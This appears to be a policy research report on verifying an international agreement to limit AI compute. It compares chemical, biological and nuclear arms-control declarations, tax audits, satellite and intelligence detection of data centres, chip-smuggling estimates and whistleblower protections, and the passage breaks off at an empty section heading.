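Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 to avert airstrikes after a chemical attack near Damascus. It declared 26 locations to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which later verified the destruction of every declared production facility and chemical. Anyone who saw only those results would have thought the programme was gone.

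By October 2024, Syria had amended its declaration 20 times, admitting to parts of the programme it had left out, according to the Syrian Network for Human Rights (SNHR). An honest owner should also amend a declaration after finding something it had overlooked, but Syria's answers to inspectors' questions were more suspicious. In 2016 the head of the OPCW complained that many were "not scientifically or technically plausible" (Al-Bab's *OPCW chief meets Syrian leader chemical weapons talks* (2025)). Inspectors listed 26 unresolved issues from 2014 onwards, and by March 2026 they had settled only seven.

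After Bashar al-Assad's government fell in December 2024, its successor let inspectors in. They had information about more than 100 further locations that might have been involved in Syria's chemical weapons programme, according to the OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026). By March 2026 they had visited more than 20 and thought Syria should perhaps have declared at least four of them. At that rate, the 100 would include about 20 sites that Syria should have declared, close to the 26 it did declare. The true number could be quite different, because inspectors did not choose the first 20 at random.

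AP (2026) reported in May that searchers had found dozens of undeclared chemical bombs and rockets in Syria. Syria's envoy put the number at more than 70 and said the teams had also found ingredients for the nerve agent sarin (The National's *Syria finds remnants of Assad's chemical weapons* (2026)). According to UN News' *Syria*, some of the rockets were of the type used in the 2013 attack, although Russia questioned how quickly the OPCW was assigning blame.

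In June the new government declared another production facility, two storage facilities and a previously undeclared ingredient for nerve agents, Rudaw reported. In August inspectors verified the destruction of 42 aerial bombs, the first chemical munitions destroyed in Syria under their supervision since 2014 (Al-Monitor, *Syria begins destroying Assad era chemical weapons*, 2026). The search continues, and in November the OPCW said its team had identified more equipment that was probably part of the programme, according to Asharq Al-Awsat (2026).

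The OPCW had therefore been right for years that the declaration was incomplete, but finding these weapons took almost 13 years and a change of government. Some may be permanently lost. Syria's army is investigating how 75 undeclared cylinders disappeared from a site near Aleppo.

### Annual forms that nobody checks

The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors. Its members agreed in 1986 to send one another information every year as a confidence-building measure, and they expanded the reporting forms in 1991. The forms now cover high-security laboratories, biodefence research, vaccine factories, unusual outbreaks and past weapons programmes. The commitment is political, with no penalty for ignoring it.

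For most of the scheme's history, fewer than half of its members filed in a typical year, and the share has been only a little higher since about 2021. Many governments that do file tick a box to say they have nothing, or nothing new, to declare, and they can keep the rest of the form from the public. As with the EU's data-centre reports, a missing report is weak evidence of cheating, since many countries that do not file have few laboratories and few officials to fill in forms.

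The Soviet Union took part from the beginning, but its forms did not disclose that it was running the largest biological weapons programme in history, which Leitenberg and Zilinskas describe in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program* (2012). Russia admitted in 1992 to having had an offensive programme, but American officials have long maintained that its account is incomplete. South Africa also had a secret biological weapons programme in the 1980s, and no international body verified that it had ended, as the IAEA did for the country's nuclear weapons programme.

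### Missiles that inspectors could count

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 is a more encouraging precedent. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to eliminate their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km, and each gave the other a list of its missiles, launchers and sites. In the summer of 1988, inspectors visited the listed sites to check the numbers. They then watched the missiles being destroyed and made further visits at short notice. By June 1991 the two countries had destroyed 2,692 missiles.

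One Soviet factory, at Votkinsk, still made a permitted missile that closely resembled a banned one, the SS-20. American inspectors lived near the plant for 13 years and checked large loads as they left, and Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. The inspectors could not go wherever they liked, so each side relied mainly on its own satellites and other intelligence to look for missiles at places missing from the lists.

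Even this declaration omitted the SS-23 missiles, a banned Soviet type, that East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Bulgaria turned out to have in 1990. The Soviet Union said it had transferred them before the treaty and no longer owned them, but American officials suspected bad faith. A company could make a similar argument about chips it had transferred to a foreign subsidiary shortly before a declaration was due, so a compute treaty would need to specify whether companies must declare chips they control but do not own.

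New START, which took effect between the United States and Russia in 2011, relied on more detailed records. Each missile and heavy bomber had its own identification number. The two governments exchanged full data twice a year and, by early 2023, had also sent each other more than 25,000 notices of changes between those exchanges. At a missile base, the hosts told inspectors how many warheads each missile carried, and the inspectors then chose one missile to examine. The hosts had to give accurate counts for all the missiles because they did not know which one the inspectors would choose.

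Inspections under the New START treaty stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. In January 2023, the US State Department said it could not certify that Russia was complying, mainly because Russia was refusing to allow inspections. The following month, Russia suspended its participation in the treaty.

### What random audits of taxpayers found

These cases can't give a rate of false reporting, because there are too few of them and the countries weren't chosen at random. The best estimate of how much difference an independent record makes comes from an experiment with about 40,000 Danish taxpayers, which Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues ran with the Danish tax authority and reported in *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?* (2011).

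Danish employers, banks and pension funds report most income directly to the tax authority, which sends each taxpayer a return with those figures filled in. The taxpayer then adds anything else, such as earnings from self-employment. For the experiment, the authority randomly chose half of the sample for thorough, unannounced audits and did not audit the other half. Because it did not select people on suspicion, the results avoid the bias in the published chip cases.

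People failed to report about 0.3% of the income that third parties had also reported, but roughly 40% of the income that no third party had reported. Overall evasion was about 2% because third parties reported about 95% of all income. If third parties had reported only about 5% and people had cheated at the same rates, they would have hidden about 38% of their income.

Many taxpayers had both kinds of income and under-reported only the kind that the authority could not already see, so the difference was not simply between honest and dishonest people. Whether the authority could already see the income also predicted evasion much better than social characteristics such as sex or marital status.

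The following year, the authority sent some employees a letter threatening an audit, which it described as either certain or 50% likely. The letters made people report more of the income that only they knew about, and the certain threat had the larger effect. Reporting of income already known from third parties barely changed, since there was almost nothing left to correct. People audited in the first year also reported more in the second.

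Audits miss some evasion. If an employer paid part of a wage in cash and did not report it to the tax authority, the employer's record and the employee's return would agree, and an auditor might find nothing wrong. Both Danish rates could therefore be too low.

The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) estimates what auditors miss and adds it to the results of its own random audits. Its detailed estimates for 2014 to 2016, published in 2022, give the share of income that individuals misreport:

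| How the IRS learns of the income | Typical examples | Share misreported |
|---|---|---|
| Third party reports it and withholds tax | Wages | 1% |
| Third party reports nearly all of it | Pensions, interest, dividends | 6% |
| Third party reports some of it | Capital gains, partnership income | 15% |
| Little or no third-party reporting | Sole traders' profits, rents | 55% |

In 2024, the IRS projected that total unpaid tax for 2022 was $696 billion before counting late payments and enforcement, largely assuming that people's behaviour had not changed since the earlier audits. The American rates do not isolate the effect of third-party reporting, because sole traders differ from employees in other ways, including how hard their tax forms are to fill in. But the rates follow the same pattern as the Danish results, even though the two countries have quite different tax systems.

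### Why some declarations held up

North Korea and South Africa had the same kind of agreement with the same agency at almost the same time. South Africa opened its archives and promised inspectors access to any place at any time. North Korea gave inspectors few operating records and refused them access to two sites. Much of this difference probably arose because South Africa had already given up its weapons and wanted other countries to believe it, whereas North Korea may have had undeclared plutonium to hide.

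Inspection rights forced North Korea to refuse access publicly, though they would not have made it open on their own. The IAEA's board declared the country in breach less than a year after its initial report. Members of the Biological Weapons Convention had no similar procedure for checking the forms the Soviet Union submitted.

Syria's legal obligations stayed the same when Assad fell, but the government's interests changed, because full disclosure now exposed its predecessor's crimes instead of its own. Similarly, someone who buys a data centre, or winds up a bankrupt owner, may have little reason to defend an earlier false declaration, so a sale or bankruptcy could be a good time to ask for a new one.

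The Danish results show that independent records matter even when the same person fills in the form under the same penalties. The IAEA similarly checks what a state reports against what its inspectors collect and against other information, including open sources and what other states provide (Krawec, 2026, *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*).

Krawec considers voluntary reports by AI developers more feasible in the near term than a compulsory, itemised inventory of hardware, because an inventory would need an international body with the power to demand it. That is probably right, but voluntary reports have much in common with the biological-weapons forms, while a compulsory inventory has more in common with the missile lists.

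### How far chips resemble uranium, missiles and wages

Chips are in one respect easier to account for than uranium, because they come in whole units with serial numbers. A uranium plant always loses some material in pipes and waste, so its books never balance exactly, and measurement error can hide a small theft. If a chip owner declares 5,000 chips and inspectors find 4,990, someone should be able to explain the other ten. Chips also come from a few factories, where inspectors could count them as they leave, as they did with missiles at Votkinsk.

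Chips are much harder to track than missiles after they leave the factory. An SS-20 was about 16 metres long and weighed roughly 37 tonnes. The 2,000 undeclared H100s in the earlier example would fit into 250 servers weighing about 130 kg each, or 33 tonnes together, and the owner could move them in vans over several nights. The two sides of the INF Treaty had to account for a few thousand missiles with no civilian use, whereas there are millions of AI chips in the world and most of them do ordinary commercial work.

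Inspectors could use americium in the glove boxes to date North Korea's plutonium work two or three years later, without North Korea's help. After an owner clears a chip's memory, no comparable physical sign shows whether the chip trained a forbidden model or answered customers' questions. The model may still exist, but its owner can copy it elsewhere or delete it. To reconstruct past use, an inspector would depend on operating records, much as the team in South Africa did, and would need a rule requiring owners to keep them.

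Slow detection also does more harm for compute than for chemical weapons. Sarin ingredients and aerial bombs hidden for more than a decade could still threaten people in 2026, whereas a chip from 2013 would be nearly useless by now, and its owner would have finished any secret training on it long ago. A compute treaty would fail if its inspectors took as long as the OPCW did to find undeclared stocks, even if they eventually found all of them.

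The tax results suggest that owners would report how many chips they have more truthfully than what the chips did, because a seller can also report the count, while often only the user knows what the chips did. Applying the tax percentages to chip owners would be a mistake, because those percentages describe individuals, most of them with modest amounts at stake. The third parties also have different incentives. A Danish employer normally wants to report wages because they reduce its taxable profit, but a chip dealer who reports a suspicious customer may lose the sale.

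## What can intelligence see of AI compute, and how often is it wrong?

A foreign intelligence service can gather evidence about AI compute without a chip dealer's cooperation. It can photograph a data centre from orbit, compare customs records, listen to phone calls or pay an engineer for information, and the owner may never find out. Some of these methods work only on large sites, and most reveal more about a building or a shipment than about what the chips compute.

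### What satellites show

Outsiders using commercial satellite images have mapped a good part of the world's AI compute. Epoch AI's *Methodology* lists three features that together distinguish a modern AI data centre from a warehouse or factory: cooling units with fans on top, rows of backup generators, and an electrical substation. The first lead usually comes from an announcement, a news story or a database. When Epoch AI's analysts read that Amazon had data centres in Madison County, Mississippi, they searched images of the county for newly cleared land and recognised the buildings because they looked like those at an Amazon site in Indiana.

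In November 2025 the map covered about 15% of the world's AI compute, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*. By December 2026 Epoch AI put the map's coverage at 46%, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%, so it could be missing anywhere from 21% to 70% of the total. Many of the missing sites are probably smaller than 100 MW. A government agency would have sharper images and more staff, but it might also be looking for owners who were trying to hide, unlike most of those on the map.

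Satellite images are especially good for checking companies' claims about construction. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* follows a 100 MW site in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates. On 21 April 2025 the builder, Khazna, announced that the "steel structures" were complete. An image taken 18 days earlier showed unfinished foundations, and the visible steel frame was only nearing completion in August. Khazna may have meant something else by the phrase, but anyone with Google Earth could see that the site would miss its original opening date in the third quarter of 2025. According to the same study, optical images are poorly suited to finding unknown data centres or tracking what happens inside them after construction ends.

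When nobody has supplied a lead, detection depends mostly on a site's size. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) concludes that satellites reliably detect sites above about 10 MW, or roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents, if the owner is not hiding them. A site that size usually needs cooling towers or large chillers, which look odd beside a building of only about 2,000 square metres. A site with 1,000 H100-equivalents has cooling units like those on a hospital or supermarket, and one with 100 fits in a 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning.

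The 10 MW limit rests on a single study, in which a classifier found every data centre above that size and missed all four below it. Testing on known data centres also gives little evidence about false alarms. Only 3% of American commercial buildings with less than about 18,500 square metres of floor space have a cooling tower, but the country has nearly six million commercial buildings, so that is still well over 100,000 places to check. Analysts would have to look at these buildings, though they could exclude most of them by the size of the towers. Aircraft and drones can take more detailed pictures from the side, but they need access to the airspace, which a state hiding data centres would refuse.

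### From cooling units to chips

Once analysts have found a site, they can estimate its power from its cooling equipment, because nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat. Epoch AI estimates the capacity of each cooling unit from its type, size and fans, multiplies by the number of units, and divides by an allowance for heat from other equipment. At a Google building in Omaha with seven cooling towers, each with two 5.5-metre fans, this method gave a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW, almost exactly the capacity in a permit document.

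Epoch AI thinks that 80% of its power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the truth. Some of its errors were much larger before it corrected them. It once calculated 1.5 GW for a Microsoft site in Wisconsin because it had mistaken air-cooled condensers for cooling towers, and it noticed the mistake only because the figure was implausibly high for a building of that size. The standard Amazon data centre has no obvious fans outside but can hold tens of thousands of Amazon's own AI chips.

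Suppose an image shows a site that can draw 100 MW in total. Epoch AI's default for a large cloud company is 1.2 watts for the whole site per watt of computing equipment, which leaves about 83 MW for the equipment. An eight-chip H100 server draws 10.2 kW, and Epoch AI adds 14% for other computing equipment, so each H100 accounts for about 1.45 kW. The Blackwell chips in Nvidia's GB200 racks, one generation later, are rated at 1.2 kW each, or about 2.09 kW with their share of everything else. Each does about 2.5 times as many 8-bit operations per second as an H100. The owner might have filled the site with chips or, say, only 60% of it:

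| | H100 | Blackwell (GB200) |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power per chip | 1.45 kW | 2.09 kW |
| Chips if the site is full | 57,000 | 40,000 |
| H100-equivalents if full | 57,000 | 101,000 |
| H100-equivalents if 60% full | 34,000 | 61,000 |

The highest estimate is about three times the lowest, even though the analyst knows the site's power exactly. That is precise enough for some purposes. At 40% of peak speed, the site could do 10²⁵ FLOP of training in about eight days on the lowest estimate and three on the highest, so a treaty body that wanted to stop runs of that size would need to inspect it either way. The uncertainty would be a much bigger problem for a body enforcing a national cap on chips.

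Other chips widen the range. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* estimates that Google's site there has 199,000 H100-equivalents using 237 MW for computing, and projects 904,000 using 395 MW by the third quarter of 2028. The same 83 MW would support about 70,000 H100-equivalents at the current ratio and 190,000 at the projected one. A site full of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips, which use more electricity for the same work, might provide only about 40,000. An owner could therefore greatly increase a site's compute by changing the chips, with little or no change to the roof.

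Partial use leads an analyst to overestimate the number of chips from a photograph but underestimate it from a meter reading. A site built for 100 MW but only 60% full has fewer chips than it could hold. If the meter reads 100 MW while the chips are running at 60% of full power, the site has about 96,000 H100s rather than the 57,000 that the simple calculation gives.

Power alone also can't show that the chips are for AI. American officials have identified 137 cryptocurrency mines with an average capacity of 75 MW, and some are as large as 500 MW. Power use doesn't identify the chips' owner or user either. Even when its analysis of a building is otherwise complete, Epoch AI sometimes can't tell which company rents the chips, because the contracts are secret. A load that rises and falls with local working hours might suggest that the chips are answering users' questions, but an operator could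 run training jobs on a similar timetable.

### Heat and electricity

Infrared images can reveal whether a site is running, which an ordinary photograph of a finished building usually can't. According to DataCentreNews UK, the satellite company SatVu says its images distinguish features 3.5 metres across, by day or night. At that resolution, an analyst might tell which of several cooling yards was warm but could not count small fans. Wasil and colleagues consider infrared promising for finding concealed data centres, though they suggest that owners could defeat it by putting the site underground or pumping the heat into a large body of water.

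Data centres need electricity, so a spy might find a large site's demand in a power company's records. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate that there are perhaps 335 to 1,325 labelled data centres of at least 10 MW worldwide, so checking all of them is conceivable. But a 100 kW site would be hidden among millions of ordinary commercial customers. A state could also keep a large site out of grid records by putting it inside a power station or giving it its own generator. Scher and Thiergart think covert generation of more than 100 MW may be possible, because the reactors on some aircraft carriers can supply that much electricity.

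### Customs records, payments and published documents

Customs records can reveal even a single server if the trader describes it honestly. Comparing two countries' records can also reveal trade that one of them missed. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. One Shanghai importer declared eight-chip Nvidia servers at $264,108 each. If the whole $3.2 billion difference were servers of that kind at that price, it would amount to about 12,000 servers, or 97,000 chips.

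Epoch AI says only that the data are "consistent with" smuggling. Countries often record the same trade differently, especially when goods pass through a free-trade zone, and some of the servers may have contained unrestricted chips. But the gap between the two figures is large, and the Chinese one may be more accurate because a Chinese importer breaks no Chinese law by declaring an Nvidia server. Neither figure shows which building received the servers. Customs records also would not include chips that China makes for itself.

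Banks can flag unusually large purchases of AI hardware, but buyers who want to avoid this usually use shell companies. A payment record may identify who ultimately paid, which a photograph cannot, but a large payment to a cloud company does not show what the customer ran.

Published procurement documents occasionally name both the buyer of AI chips and the purpose. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* draws on thousands of AI-related procurement documents that the Chinese military published over three years, and concludes that the military is buying advanced American chips. But a procurement notice may describe chips that never arrived. Quartz reports that Chinese companies plan to install more than 115,000 restricted Nvidia chips in about three dozen data centres in the western deserts. Divided equally, that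 would be some 3,200 chips per site, or about 6 MW if they were H100s. Satellites might miss sites of that size, so it would be hard to confirm from images alone that the chips had never arrived.

### Calls, agents and trackers

Whether an intelligence service can intercept a call or recruit an agent depends more on how many people know about a site than on how much electricity it uses. A covert project with 1,000 chips and 20 trusted staff could avoid both interception and recruitment. One with 100,000 chips would need builders, electricians, network engineers and suppliers, any of whom might mention it on an insecure phone. Baker and colleagues count national intelligence, including agents, hacking and interception, as one of six largely independent ways to verify an agreement, but call its effectiveness "unclear". They treat satellite images as a less robust supplement.

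Hacking and human agents are the only remote methods likely to reveal what chips are for. An intruder in a developer's network could read the training plans, and an agent on the staff could describe the model. Heavy security does not rule this out. *“Ingenuity” Could Not Prevent Atom Bomb Espionage*, from the Federation of American Scientists, recounts how Soviet agents "effectively penetrated" the Manhattan Project, the American programme to build the first atomic bombs, despite an elaborate counter-intelligence effort. But that project employed more than 100,000 people, while a secret training run might need only a few dozen who understood its purpose.

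An intercepted message can be genuine and still mislead. In 2002, American intelligence picked up Iraqi officers discussing removing the words "nerve agents" from wireless instructions, which sounded as if they were hiding a weapon. In *Saddam's Delusions* (2006), Woods, Lacey and Murray conclude from captured documents and interviews that Iraq was by then trying to make sure it complied with UN resolutions. An intercepted order to delete a training log could be just as ambiguous.

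Reuters reported in August 2025 that American authorities had also hidden trackers in shipments of AI servers they thought likely to be diverted to China, sometimes in the packaging and sometimes in the servers. A tracker can follow one box to a particular warehouse, which is far more precise than a customs record. It stops being useful when the battery dies or somebody finds it, and smugglers know to look for trackers. Because officials choose shipments that look suspicious, the trackers can't show what share of all exports ends up in China.

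### How many chips are in China?

Estimates of smuggling combine several of these sources. CNAS, a Washington think tank, concluded that press reports suggested tens to hundreds of thousands of chips were smuggled in 2024 (CNAS (2025)). One order of servers with 2,400 H100s was worth $120 million, or $50,000 per chip, well above the roughly $33,000 per chip that the Shanghai customs form implies. If that price was typical, smuggled chips were expensive, but buyers could still get them.

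Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a later and higher estimate of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents smuggled into China by the end of 2025. Its median is 660,000, about a third of all the compute in China. Indictments and press investigations point to nearly 300,000. The lower bound therefore implies that almost all the smuggling is already publicly known, while the median implies that more than half has gone unnoticed. The size of the unnoticed part has to be a judgement, because indictments and press investigations cover only the smuggling that was found.

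Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has said there is "no evidence of any AI chip diversion" and that servers weighing nearly two tons are easy to track. Quartz reports that Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department's head of export controls, publicly contradicted him. Huang has a strong commercial interest in the matter, and the criminal cases since then support Kessler.

Estimates of Huawei's production differ even more. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* cites reports that Huawei made 200,000 Ascend 910B chips in 2024 and was then aiming for 400,000, a mix of the 910B and the newer 910C. In June 2025, Kessler told Congress that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. A few months later, SemiAnalysis estimated Huawei's 2025 output at about 800,000.

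Part of the disagreement may be about what to count. A 910C contains two dies, the pieces of silicon that do the computing, so a count of dies can be twice a count of finished chips. Huawei also had a large stock of dies made by the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, apparently without TSMC realising who the customer was. An analyst could include chips assembled from that stock or count only what Chinese factories produced. Total computing power also depends on the mix of models, because a 910B is worth about a third of an H100 and a 910C about four-fifths. Kessler's 200,000 chips could be as few as 65,000 H100-equivalents, and SemiAnalysis's 800,000 could be as many as 640,000.

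Kessler's department runs the export controls, and a low figure suggests that they work. Nvidia would prefer officials to believe that Huawei is catching up, because that strengthens its case for selling more chips to China. Neither interest shows that a figure is wrong, but a treaty negotiator would want to see how each side counted.

### How much could stay hidden?

Published work on covert data centres mostly estimates how much compute a state could hide, with less on the probability of finding a given site. Koopmanschap and Barten judge that 100,000 H100-equivalents would be hard to hide, but that nobody could rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000. They also derive a rough ceiling from sales. Epoch AI traced the owners of 15.7 million of the 20.2 million AI chips that companies have made. Koopmanschap and Barten think most of the rest are traceable too, which would leave about a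 million unaccounted for. But knowing who bought a chip doesn't establish where it is, as the dispute over Megaspeed's warehouses showed, so a hidden cluster could also include some of the 15.7 million traced chips.

*AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario by the AI Futures Project in which the United States and China agree to restrain AI development, is more optimistic. It estimates that the two governments could track down 98.5% of existing chips, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*. For the remainder, a passage quoted in the discussion of *Additional research for Plan A* estimates that if China began diverting chips a year before the deal, it could acquire between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute (an 80% interval) without giving the United States "unambiguous evidence". The median is 1.5 million H100-equivalents.

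The percentages are small because the scenario has so much compute, about 200 million H100-equivalents by the start of 2029. At 40% of peak speed, 1.5 million H100s could do 10²⁵ FLOP in less than five hours. The estimate also assumes that the United States carries out its side of the plan competently. The authors say their team members had different intuitions about covert projects and that they remain quite uncertain. "Unambiguous evidence" is a demanding standard, so American officials might strongly suspect a project that counts as undetected here.

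### When intelligence counted weapons

Intelligence services have been counting hidden weapons for much longer than chips, and in some cases better evidence appeared later:

| Subject | Estimate at the time | Later evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet launchers for intercontinental missiles, mid-1961 | 50 to 100 | About 4 |
| Iraqi nuclear sites, January 1991 | 2 on the American target list | More than 20 |
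| Soviet nuclear warheads, 1986 | About 33,000 | 40,000 to 45,000 |
| Iraqi chemical weapons agents, October 2002 | 100 to 500 tonnes | No stockpile |

The first of these errors became known as the missile gap. In the late 1950s, American analysts knew that the Soviet Union had tested a long-range missile. They estimated how many it could build, but had few pictures of the places where it might have deployed them. Satellite photography began in August 1960, and by September 1961 the official estimate had fallen to between 10 and 25 launchers. The new evidence corrected most of the overestimate within about a year. But for much of the 1960s, American estimates of *future* Soviet missile numbers were too low, because satellites could photograph silos but not plans to build more.

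Warheads are small and kept in bunkers, so satellites were much less help in counting them. In 1993 Russia's atomic energy minister, Viktor Mikhailov, said that the Soviet stockpile had peaked at 45,000 warheads, about 12,000 more than Western analysts had generally believed. His figure is also a self-report that nobody has fully checked, and some later estimates are closer to 40,000. AI chips pose a similar problem, because an analyst can see the building but has to infer what is inside.

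Within 12 years, American intelligence greatly underestimated Iraq's weapons programmes and then greatly overestimated them. Before the 1991 war, American planners knew of two nuclear targets, but inspectors later found more than 20 sites, according to the US Air Force's *Gulf War Air Power Survey* (1993). That failure gave analysts good reason to suspect Iraq of hiding things again. In October 2002 the American intelligence agencies jointly judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. After the invasion, the Iraq Survey Group found no stockpiles and no revived nuclear programme. The judgement about biological weapons had relied partly on an informant's false testimony.

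Intelligence agencies succeeded in detecting Fordow, an Iranian uranium-enrichment plant built inside a mountain near Qom and designed for about 3,000 centrifuges. American, British and French intelligence had been watching it for some years when Iran told the IAEA about it on 21 September 2009, apparently because Iran had learned that they knew. The three governments announced the discovery four days later, more than two years before Iran began enriching uranium there. The detection therefore met Wasil and colleagues' standard of early warning, which requires detecting a violation before the violator gains an advantage.

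A year later North Korea showed a visiting American scientist, Siegfried Hecker, what appeared to be 2,000 working centrifuges at Yongbyon, one of the most closely photographed nuclear sites in the world. It had installed them after inspectors left in April 2009, in a building the inspectors already knew. American officials had suspected an enrichment programme but do not seem to have known about this hall. A developer could hide chips in the same way, by installing them in an existing warehouse.

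None of this gives an error rate, because historians remember the worst mistakes and the best discoveries. *Accuracy of Forecasts in Strategic Intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2014) scored a broader set of 1,514 forecasts from intelligence reports. The analysts were good at distinguishing events that would happen from those that wouldn't, and their main fault was too little confidence. But those forecasts were mostly about political events. Estimating a hidden stockpile is probably harder, and analysts may wait decades to learn whether they were right.

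### Secrecy, politics and concealment

Intelligence agencies often withhold the evidence that would let others judge their claims. The governments that found Fordow kept quiet for years, partly to protect their sources and strengthen their case. A similar delay in reporting compute could last longer than the training run. Secrecy can also hide experts' doubts. In 2002 the US Energy Department's experts thought that aluminium tubes bought by Iraq were probably for rockets, not centrifuges. The classified estimate recorded their dissent, but the public version released the same month did not name the agencies that disagreed.

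Political and institutional interests affect estimates even if nobody orders an analyst to change one. In the debate over Soviet missiles, the US Air Force, which wanted more missiles of its own, gave the highest figures, while the Army and Navy thought there were only a few. An official inquiry into the Iraq estimate found no evidence that politicians had forced analysts to alter their conclusions, but it did find that the analysts worked in an atmosphere that discouraged doubt. An agency asked whether China has a secret AI cluster could face similar pressure, in either direction, depending on whether its government wanted to sign a treaty or leave one.

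States can mislead analysts by exaggerating what they have as well as by hiding it. Nikita Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", which helped make the missile gap believable. Saddam Hussein wanted to persuade the UN that he had no forbidden weapons, but preferred to keep Iran unsure. A state with few chips might build large halls and cooling yards and leave the halls half empty, which would lead Epoch AI's method to overestimate its compute.

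### Are data centres easier to find than laboratories?

Large AI sites have features that a weapons laboratory lacks. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, it is "hard to hide the massive chillers". Intelligence services found the Fordow plant even though its centrifuges would have needed well under 1 MW. A cluster of 100,000 H100s needs more than 100 times as much electricity, and its owner must remove all the resulting heat. The poor record on Iraqi weapons and Soviet warheads is therefore probably too pessimistic a guide for a site that large.

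The comparison with missile sites is less reassuring once an analyst has found the data centre. A launch pad for an intercontinental missile has an obvious purpose, but a data centre's roof looks the same whether the work inside is permitted or forbidden. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the American government cannot know how China uses compute unless cloud companies check their customers.

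The ease of spotting large sites also matters less if a violation needs little compute. A site with 10,000 H100s is near the lower limit of what satellites reliably find, but 1,000 H100s could do enough training in a month to break the ban drafted by Scher and colleagues. Those 1,000 chips would need less than 2 MW, and their cooling equipment could look like a supermarket's from above. Intelligence services would have to find such a site through a purchase record, an intercepted message or somebody who worked there.

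## What do whistleblowers add, and when do they mislead?

Whistleblowers may expose sites that satellites miss. A site with 1,000 chips may look like a supermarket from above, but people still have to order the servers, wire the hall and write the training code. Scher and colleagues rate whistleblower programmes as very useful for checking other countries' compliance at every size from 16 to 100,000 H100-equivalents. They rate satellite images as only somewhat useful at 1,000 and give them no role at 100. These ratings are judgements, and other writers are less sure. Scher and Thiergart call whistleblower programmes and interviews "likely to be effective", but Baker and colleagues call their effectiveness "unclear", because it depends on how many accomplices a violator needs and how loyal they are.

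### What insiders know

Different staff would know about different violations. The table applies a list by Baker and colleagues to the invented companies Alder Cloud, Birch Data Centres and Cedar Labs.

| What someone is hiding | Who could know |
|---|---|
| A false account of a declared training run | Cedar's researchers and engineers; the managers who ordered it |
| An extra job on declared chips | Cedar's engineers; Alder's cluster staff |
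| A site missing from the declaration | Builders, maintenance staff and guards; suppliers of chips and power; finance and legal staff |

The omitted site has the most potential witnesses. Insiders can also know things that no photograph shows. A researcher knows what a model is for, a company lawyer may know which Chinese parent stands behind a tenant, and a warehouse clerk may know that 500 of the boxes inspectors counted were empty. The smugglers who described how they had fooled Super Micro's inspectors had this kind of knowledge.

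Most of these people know only part of the facts. An electrician who wired a hall for 250 servers knows the hall exists but not whether Alder declared it, and could report a declared site in good faith. Baker and colleagues suggest letting employees check the parts of a declaration that concern their own work. An employee could then spot a false entry without knowing that anyone had planned a violation.

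### Employees, defectors and agents

If an Alder employee tells the American government that Alder has hidden 2,000 chips, the employee's own state can protect them from dismissal. An engineer who tells a foreign inspectorate about a secret government project is in much greater danger, because their state may regard the report as treason and employment law would not protect them.

Agents recruited by an intelligence service count here as intelligence rather than as whistleblowers, because the service chooses, pays and directs them, usually in secret. The boundary is not always clear, since someone who volunteers information may agree to go back to work and collect more. The distinction matters to a treaty because a state might let its engineers talk to inspectors under agreed rules but would not let a rival recruit them.

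### Proposals for a treaty

Article X of the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would protect anyone, including suppliers, contractors and public officials, who in good faith gives credible information about a violation. It would also protect relatives who help or are at risk, and void secrecy agreements that forbid such reports. The treaty's technical body would run a confidential channel that accepts anonymous reports, and member states would offer informants and their families asylum, travel documents and safe transit. Mistreating an informant would breach the treaty.

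Another paragraph seriously weakens the article by requiring the technical body to give the United States and China everything it receives, unfiltered. The body would still have to protect informants' names. But if someone reported a hidden hall that only 20 Chinese engineers had ever entered, the report would go to Beijing, and the security services there could work out who had talked. Whistleblowers' reports would need an exception to the sharing rule.

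Baker and colleagues pay more attention to states that try to stop employees from getting a message out. Encrypted email doesn't help much if the state has compromised an employee's computer or has a camera over their desk. They propose that the relevant employees regularly visit a nearby building that the inspectors control, always for the same length of time, so that an employee who reports something does not stand out. Sending everyone would be impractical at a company like TSMC, which has about 100,000 staff. The state might also send impostors or leave out the people who know most. Inspectors could check the visitors against published papers and social media, and test whether they know what their supposed jobs require.

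During the same visits, inspectors could interview people who don't want to report anything. Accomplices would have to keep their lies consistent, which is harder for a large group. The two sides would agree on the questions in advance to prevent interviews from being used to steal trade secrets. Scher and colleagues put interviews in a separate article, on restricted research, and allow the researcher's home state to oversee them. Interviewees are unlikely to admit much in front of their own government, so the private visits would probably reveal more.

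Baker and colleagues would pay whistleblowers a reward only after independent confirmation of their claims, to discourage invented accusations. Scher and colleagues mention payment in their notes but leave it out of Article X, because governments may see rewards as paying citizens to betray their own country.

### Channels that exist now

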